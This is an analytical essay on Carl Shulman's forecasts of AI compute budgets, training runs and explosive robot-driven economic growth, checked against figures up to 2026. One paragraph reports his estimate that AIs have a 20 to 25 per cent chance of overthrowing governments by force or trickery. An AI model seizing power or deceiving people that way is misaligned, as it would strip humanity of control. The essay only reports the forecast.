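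Shulman thought the budgets were realistic. He said a $1 billion run was "absolutely going to happen". In 2021 Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, accounted for less than 10 per cent of the revenue of its manufacturer TSMC, so existing factories could switch a lot of capacity to AI. He thought this would be enough for a $10 billion run, and that better chips would help reach $100 billion. A trillion-dollar run would need many new factories. When Patel suggested that $100 billion might buy human-level AI, or something that could help significantly with AI research, Shulman said this might be "on the earlier end" but he would not rule it out.

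Such a build-up can happen only once, because companies cannot keep multiplying AI's share of the economy and the field will run out of physicists and other scientists to recruit. If AI is still short of human level by then, budgets will grow only about as fast as the economy. At 2 per cent a year, a tenfold increase takes 116 years. Shulman therefore thought advanced AI was unusually likely to arrive in the ten years after 2023, and expected progress to slow if it did not.

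The 45 per cent figure is sensitive to the ends of the range, which are partly guesswork. Shulman and Bostrom's estimate for evolution is about 10^38.5 to 10^51.5 operations in total. A ceiling of 10^35 therefore assumes a reduction of 3.5 to 16.5 orders of magnitude, and in 2012 they found no good basis for estimating its size. With a ceiling of 10^45, the same decade would get less than a quarter of the probability.

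Better software has the opposite effect. If it halves the computation needed every 8 months, effective compute grows by another 4.5 orders of magnitude in ten years, and the build-up covers nearly the whole range. Someone who shares Sandberg's 2010 doubts can object to the method itself, because faster computers do not by themselves make a missing insight more likely.

The shorter timeline also partly explains why Shulman's estimate of the risk of an AI takeover rose from about 10 per cent in the 2000s to between 20 and 25 per cent in 2023. He told Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* that he had hoped for 40 or 50 years to prepare, but only about 15 had passed and AI was already advancing very rapidly. The estimate covers AIs overthrowing the world's governments by force or trickery, and excludes futures in which people willingly share their society with AIs.

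### Training runs and forecasts up to December 2026

The build-up has continued. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has been doubling every nine months. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. If that growth continued, the company would be spending at an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2027. These sums cover all the company's computing, including serving customers, so they are much larger than the cost of any one training run.

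Individual runs seem to have grown more slowly. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a statement by Anthropic that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 operations, including training after the main run, and that many used considerably less. Another user replied that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. At Shulman's pace of 4.5 tenfold steps a decade, the largest runs would have reached about 4 × 10^26 operations by December 2026, which is more than most of these Claude models used, though perhaps not more than the strongest did.

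The cost of training is further behind his forecast. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, and $1 billion pays for about 7 × 10^26 operations. On these assumptions, most of Anthropic's 2026 models cost well under the $1 billion that Shulman treated as certain, and $100 billion is still a long way off.

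Capabilities have nevertheless advanced very quickly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI reached 94 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by September 2026. That month AI also seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous open questions, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems in mathematics. If this took training runs with only about ten times the computation of those in 2023, the computation needed for human-level AI may be near the low end of Shulman's range. That favours an early date, but it also means giant training runs have mattered less than he expected. Todd lists three sources of progress besides the main training run: reinforcement learning, letting models compute for longer before they answer, and software that lets them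 act as agents.

Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
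|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by METR | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Solving a major open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

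Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most. He attributes his errors partly to doubt about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Shulman had described a similar pattern to Patel in 2023, saying that AI had improved on a test of graduate-level knowledge much faster than researchers and students had predicted.

Todd did not score Shulman, who gave no figures for 2025 or 2026 for such a table. The results fit Shulman's view that AI would advance unusually fast this decade, but high scores in mathematics and programming do not show that AI can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. His ten-year window runs to 2033, and about a third of it has passed.

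## Explosive growth of the physical economy

### Machines that build more machines

Shulman expected an intelligence explosion to start in data centres and soon spread to mines, factories and power stations, because AI would remove the limit that human labour sets on growth. A country today can save more and build more factories, but its workforce hardly changes, so each new factory has fewer people to run it and adds less than the last. If AI and robots can do the workers' jobs, the economy can build its workforce as it builds everything else. Its growth rate then depends on how long the whole industrial system takes to copy itself.

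In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman defended a doubling time of well under a year, compared with about 15 years for the world economy today. He thought it more likely than not that the transition to such growth would happen, or at least clearly begin, within 20 years, or by about 2044.

Billions of AI researchers would find better designs and materials, but industry could also grow by copying what it already has. Japan's economy is much larger than Singapore's mainly because Japan has many more people doing similar work. Shulman was therefore not troubled by the objection that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. Forecasts of local storms might reach only a week or so further ahead in an economy a trillion times larger, but that economy could still run vastly more machines. His estimates of the doubling time still depend on invention, because they assume large falls in cost.

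### Robots from car factories

Shulman based his estimate of robot production on existing factories. In 2023 he told Patel that the robot industry made only hundreds of thousands of machines a year, while car makers produced over 60 million vehicles and had revenue of more than $2 trillion. He thought that converted car factories could make about a billion human-sized robots a year. American industry had switched to military production within several years during the Second World War, without help from AI.

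The figure of a billion robots is based on weight. If a car weighs 1,500 kilograms, 60 million cars weigh 90 billion kilograms, or 90 kilograms for each of a billion robots. The car industry's revenue of $2 trillion would allow only $2,000 per robot, whereas Shulman put the price of a good industrial robot at about $50,000. He acknowledged that such robots cost more per kilogram than cars, but expected automation and mass production to cut the cost, perhaps to $5,000. At that price, a billion robots would cost $5 trillion, still more than twice the industry's revenue.

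Until there were enough robots, people would do the physical work. An AI could guide an untrained worker through a smartphone and headset, drawing on more expertise than any human supervisor has. Shulman guessed that physical movement makes up about 10 per cent of work today, so a rich country could expand its manual labour about tenfold by moving people out of office jobs.

He then estimated how quickly robots could reproduce themselves. A factory worker might earn $50,000 a year. A robot that matched the best workers and ran day and night might do several hundred thousand dollars' worth of work a year, repaying a $50,000 price within months. But an economy that doubles every year has to spread the cost of its factories over one year's output instead of a decade's. Shulman thought this would raise capital costs about tenfold, and that cheaper designs and larger production runs would offset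 the increase. On these assumptions, the number of robots would double in less than a year, and later every few months.

Both tenfold figures are approximate, and the result depends on their roughly cancelling out. The estimate also starts from today's wages, which would fall as robots became common. Shulman warned that a robot's financial return would diverge from its physical ability to produce more robots, but his calculation still uses prices as a proxy for the materials and machine time needed to build a new one.

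### Chips, solar panels and organisms

Shulman told 80,000 Hours that Nvidia's H100 chip, which cost about $30,000, performs roughly as many operations per second as a human brain, though with less memory. If software let the chip do work worth $100 an hour, it would earn back its price in 300 hours, or twelve and a half days of continuous use.

Building chip factories quickly would make chips more expensive. TSMC had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and owned plant and equipment worth about $100 billion. It would have to charge $170 billion for the same chips, or 2.4 times as much, to recover the full value of those assets in one year. Even if the price of an H100 rose in proportion, to about $73,000, the chip would earn that back in a month.

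This calculation shows that buyers could afford a rapid expansion, but a chip factory takes years to build. Shulman replied that chip makers expand cautiously because they fear a fall in demand and have to recruit and train specialists. Both obstacles would shrink if demand were assured and AI supplied the expertise. But the fastest growth he cited for makers of complex products was 30 to 50 per cent a year, or a doubling every 20 to 32 months, which is far slower than doubling every few months.

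For energy, Shulman used the time a solar panel takes to generate the energy used to make it. Studies put this at under a year for the best panels, and about eight months for some thin-film panels in equatorial deserts. Rapid expansion would lengthen this time, because the energy used to build the factories would be spread over fewer panels. He still thought innovation could bring the doubling time down to about a month. He pointed out that the price of solar panels had fallen from about $1,800 a watt in the 1950s to about $1, but price is an imperfect guide to the energy needed to make them.

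Living things show that faster copying is physically possible. Some cyanobacteria, which live on sunlight, double in 12 hours, and duckweed doubles in a couple of days. Wiblin objected that larger and more complicated organisms reproduce more slowly, so an economy might take years to double. Shulman accepted this trend but attributed much of it to scarce food and slow learning. Chickens bred for meat grow enormous in six weeks if they have unlimited feed. A trained AI can be copied, so each new copy doesn't have to learn everything from the beginning as a child does.

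Chickens depend on farmers to deliver their feed, while an industrial system would have to make its own refined metals and chip-making equipment. Organisms are good evidence that doubling within months is physically possible, but much weaker evidence about when engineers could achieve it.

### The energy limit

Growth at this speed could not continue on Earth for long. About 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. Capturing 5 to 10 per cent of it would provide 1.25 to 2.5 million watts for each of 8 billion people, which Shulman rounded to a million. If computers and robots became as energy-efficient as human brains and bodies, a million watts could run 50,000 brain equivalents at 20 watts each, or 10,000 robots at 100 watts each.

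Humanity now uses about 10^13 watts, and that could grow roughly a thousandfold, or ten doublings. If energy use doubled every three months, it would reach the limit in two and a half years. Nuclear power would not raise this limit, which is set by how much heat Earth can release into space. Shulman expected further growth to move off the planet, where, by his estimate, about 2 billion times as much solar energy is available.

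### What growth models predict

Shulman said that most economists thought explosive growth very unlikely, even though their own models tend to predict it once AI can replace labour. Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed the arguments on both sides in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) and put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth this century at about even. They define explosive growth as world output rising more than 30 per cent above its previous peak in a year. At that rate the economy would double every 32 months, so their claim is much weaker than Shulman's. Shulman gave them feedback, and Open Philanthropy, which he advised, funded them, so their review is not wholly independent support.

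Their simplest model keeps technology constant and lets savings buy either ordinary capital or AI workers. Growth exceeds 30 per cent a year if

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where c is the cost of computing and electricity for an AI that does one person's work, and s is the share of output that the economy saves. From the price of hardware in 2023 and an estimate of the brain's computing power, Erdil and Besiroglu put c at about $15,000. The condition then holds if the economy saves at least 20 per cent of its output, as Western countries have done in the past.

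The model also provides a check on Shulman's shorter doubling times. If c fell tenfold, to $1,500, growth would be about five times as fast, and output would double every five or six months at the same savings rate. This assumes that AI software matches the brain's efficiency and that no input, such as land or energy, runs short.

In a second model, output also funds research. Growth then accelerates if doubling the stock of machines, including AI workers, raises output by more than about 60 per cent without new technology. Erdil and Besiroglu regard this as fairly strong evidence, but warn against high confidence because both models are being applied far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

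### Work that stays slow

Shulman said the most common objection is based on the Baumol effect. When some industries become much more productive, their products become cheap, and industries that improved less take up a larger share of spending. Farming was once most of the economy and is now a small part of it, so another leap in farm productivity would add little to total output. AI might likewise make many things abundant and leave growth dependent on whatever AI cannot improve.

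Shulman thought many versions of this argument relied on the unstated assumption that AI would be unable to do some human job, such as management. He also pointed out that people had become far richer even as farming shrank as a share of the economy. For the slow sector to prevent explosive growth, people would have to value its products so highly that a thousandfold increase in everything else hardly mattered. His extreme example was a society that cared only about time spent with the original *Mona Lisa*.

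A simple calculation shows what the two sides need to assume. Suppose that a share h of the economy depends on people and cannot grow, while output from the rest grows X-fold. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, which means that plenty of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other, total output is multiplied by

1 ÷ ((1 − h)/X + h)

The table shows annual growth when output from the automated part doubles every year.

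| Share that depends on people | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 20% | 11% | 6% | 2 times today's output |
| 10% | 82% | 69% | 53% | 36% | 10 times |
| 1% | 98% | 96% | 93% | 86% | 100 times |

If human labour limits half the economy, growth exceeds 30 per cent for only a year. If it limits 10 per cent, growth exceeds that rate for four years and output grows more than sixfold. Shulman's forecast is therefore consistent with a Baumol effect only if that share is small.

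Some economists expect customers' preference for human service to limit growth. In response, Shulman gave the example of a robot nanny that is available day and night, never loses patience and has learned from millions of other children. He thought most parents would choose it over a person. Those who insisted on a human nanny would have to find someone willing to do the job in a society where everyone was rich. His answer is less convincing for services that people value because a human provides them, such as sport or friendship, though these would have to become a large part of spending to slow the economy much.

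Shulman took fixed delays more seriously. Some processes, such as pregnancy, take a set amount of time that adding workers cannot shorten. If building a factory required a crystal that took a year to grow, that would limit the doubling time. He had looked for an essential process of this kind and had not found a good candidate, but he invited suggestions.

### Regulation and institutions

Governments could also block the construction that Shulman described, just as rich countries already restrict housing and nuclear power. He replied that these restrictions survive because lifting them would bring only modest gains. A country that allowed a robot economy might raise its income a hundredfold and gain a military advantage, so places such as the United Arab Emirates would have a strong reason to permit it. Other countries would then have to follow or fall behind.

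This argument is weaker if the great powers agree to slow down together. Shulman thought they might, and he thought an economy doubling every year instead of every month would be easier to manage safely. But he doubted they would give up most of the growth.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect delays even if no one deliberately slows AI down. They think AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but that human and organisational change will determine how quickly it has effects. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They treat such bottlenecks as problems to work on, for instance by testing drugs in computer simulations. Kapoor and Narayanan developed this view earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to electricity and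 the internet.

Shulman agreed that people slow the adoption of today's AI. He expected this to change once AI could manage companies, because management is highly paid and firms that automated it would outcompete the rest. If the law required a human to make a decision, that person might approve whatever the AI recommended. Competition is a good reason to expect faster adoption in business, but a weaker one where a regulator or hospital must give approval first.

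The two sides also differ about how close AI is to such work. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on long, open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. Running a company is also open-ended, so the change Shulman expected may come later than scores in mathematics and programming suggest.

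### The 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky

In 2021, Shulman and Yudkowsky discussed how much AI would change the economy before it reached human level. Shulman expected human-level AI to bring an intelligence explosion within a year, but said that "tons of economic value is likely to leak out before that". He went through the American economy industry by industry, looking for places where the law already allowed automation. Manufacturing was worth trillions of dollars, finance and hospitality around a trillion each, and software nearly half a trillion. Even in medicine and law, a licensed professional could pass on a machine's advice. He thought AI could more than double GDP despite strong Baumol effects, with highly persuasive chatbots working in sales and coaching manual workers.

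Yudkowsky thought this was too optimistic. He expected the economy to carry on much as usual until shortly before the end of the world, and pointed out that nobody had fenced off new cities for robotic cars, although existing technology would allow it. He also argued that similar reasoning would have led someone in early 2020 to predict, wrongly, that some country would rush out Covid vaccines before American regulators approved them. Shulman answered that pharmaceuticals are unusually heavily regulated, and that past growth figures already reflect the normal amount of foolish decision-making. He admitted losing an even-odds bet that the United States would control the pandemic.

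Shulman gave no date for any industry, so the doubling of GDP cannot count as a failed forecast. He was more definite about chips, predicting that their use in AI would keep growing at enormous rates and that the buyers would profit. Yudkowsky also thought this growth likely, and added that it could happen in a world that stayed "economically sad".

### The signs he named

Wiblin asked why economic growth had been flat or falling for 50 years if a transformation was coming. Shulman answered that computers had so far done only a small share of the economy's tasks and had supplied little computing power compared with human brains. Even 10 million H100 chips would add only about one brain equivalent for every 800 people. Each time computing power had doubled, the computer industry's revenue had risen by about a fifth of a doubling. He expected that fraction to rise towards one, or beyond, as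 AI learned to do more kinds of work.

The fraction reflects how fast prices fall. If it is one fifth, computing power has to grow 32-fold for revenue to double, so the price of a unit falls 16-fold. If it is one, the price does not fall, because buyers find enough valuable uses for everything the industry can make.

Recent figures are well above one fifth. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from $30.8 billion in the quarter ending October 2024 to $51.2 billion a year later, or about 0.7 of a doubling. According to Epoch AI, new AI computing capacity has been doubling every nine months, or 1.3 doublings a year. Dividing 0.7 by 1.3 gives a little over one half. The comparison is rough because it sets one company against the whole market and the periods do not match exactly.

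OpenAI's figures suggest a higher fraction. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, reported in January 2026 that annualised revenue had grown from $2 billion in 2023 to over $20 billion in 2025, while the electrical capacity of its computing rose from 0.2 to about 1.9 gigawatts. Both grew roughly tenfold, which would put the fraction near one, but newer chips do more computation per watt, so OpenAI's computing power grew faster than its electrical capacity and the true fraction is lower. Chip sales also reflect what AI companies hope to earn later, and could fall if customers spend less than expected.

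In a related prediction, Shulman expected AI chips to bring in a larger share of TSMC's revenue than the company forecast. TSMC had said in 2023 that the share was 6 per cent and that it expected this to reach the teens within five years. In January 2025 it reported that the share for 2024 was already close to the mid-teens, so its forecast had been much too low.

In the second half of his 2023 interview with Patel, Shulman predicted that interest rates would rise, because investors who could double their money quickly would demand high returns on other investments. He expected the effect to appear first in the value of AI companies and chip makers. Nvidia's value has since risen as he predicted, from about $1 trillion when the interview appeared to more than $5 trillion in October 2025. But he also said that if investors expected the world economy to take off within ten years, AI companies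 would make up a large fraction of all investments, and Nvidia's $5 trillion was only a few per cent of the value of the world's shares. Shulman accepted that his view contradicted the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect what is known.

Interest rates have provided little evidence for Shulman's forecasts. The yield on ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds was about 1.5 per cent in June 2023 and mostly between 1.7 and 2.3 per cent during 2025. Government borrowing and central bank policy could easily explain a rise this small.

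The physical economy shows no sign of a take-off. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, almost the same as the year before and far below a billion. The International Monetary Fund put world economic growth at around 3 per cent in both 2024 and 2025, and in January 2026 it forecast a similar rate for that year. Shulman expected robots and growth to accelerate only after AI had become far more capable, so these figures are consistent with his forecast, as well as with Yudkowsky's picture of booming chip sales in an otherwise ordinary economy.
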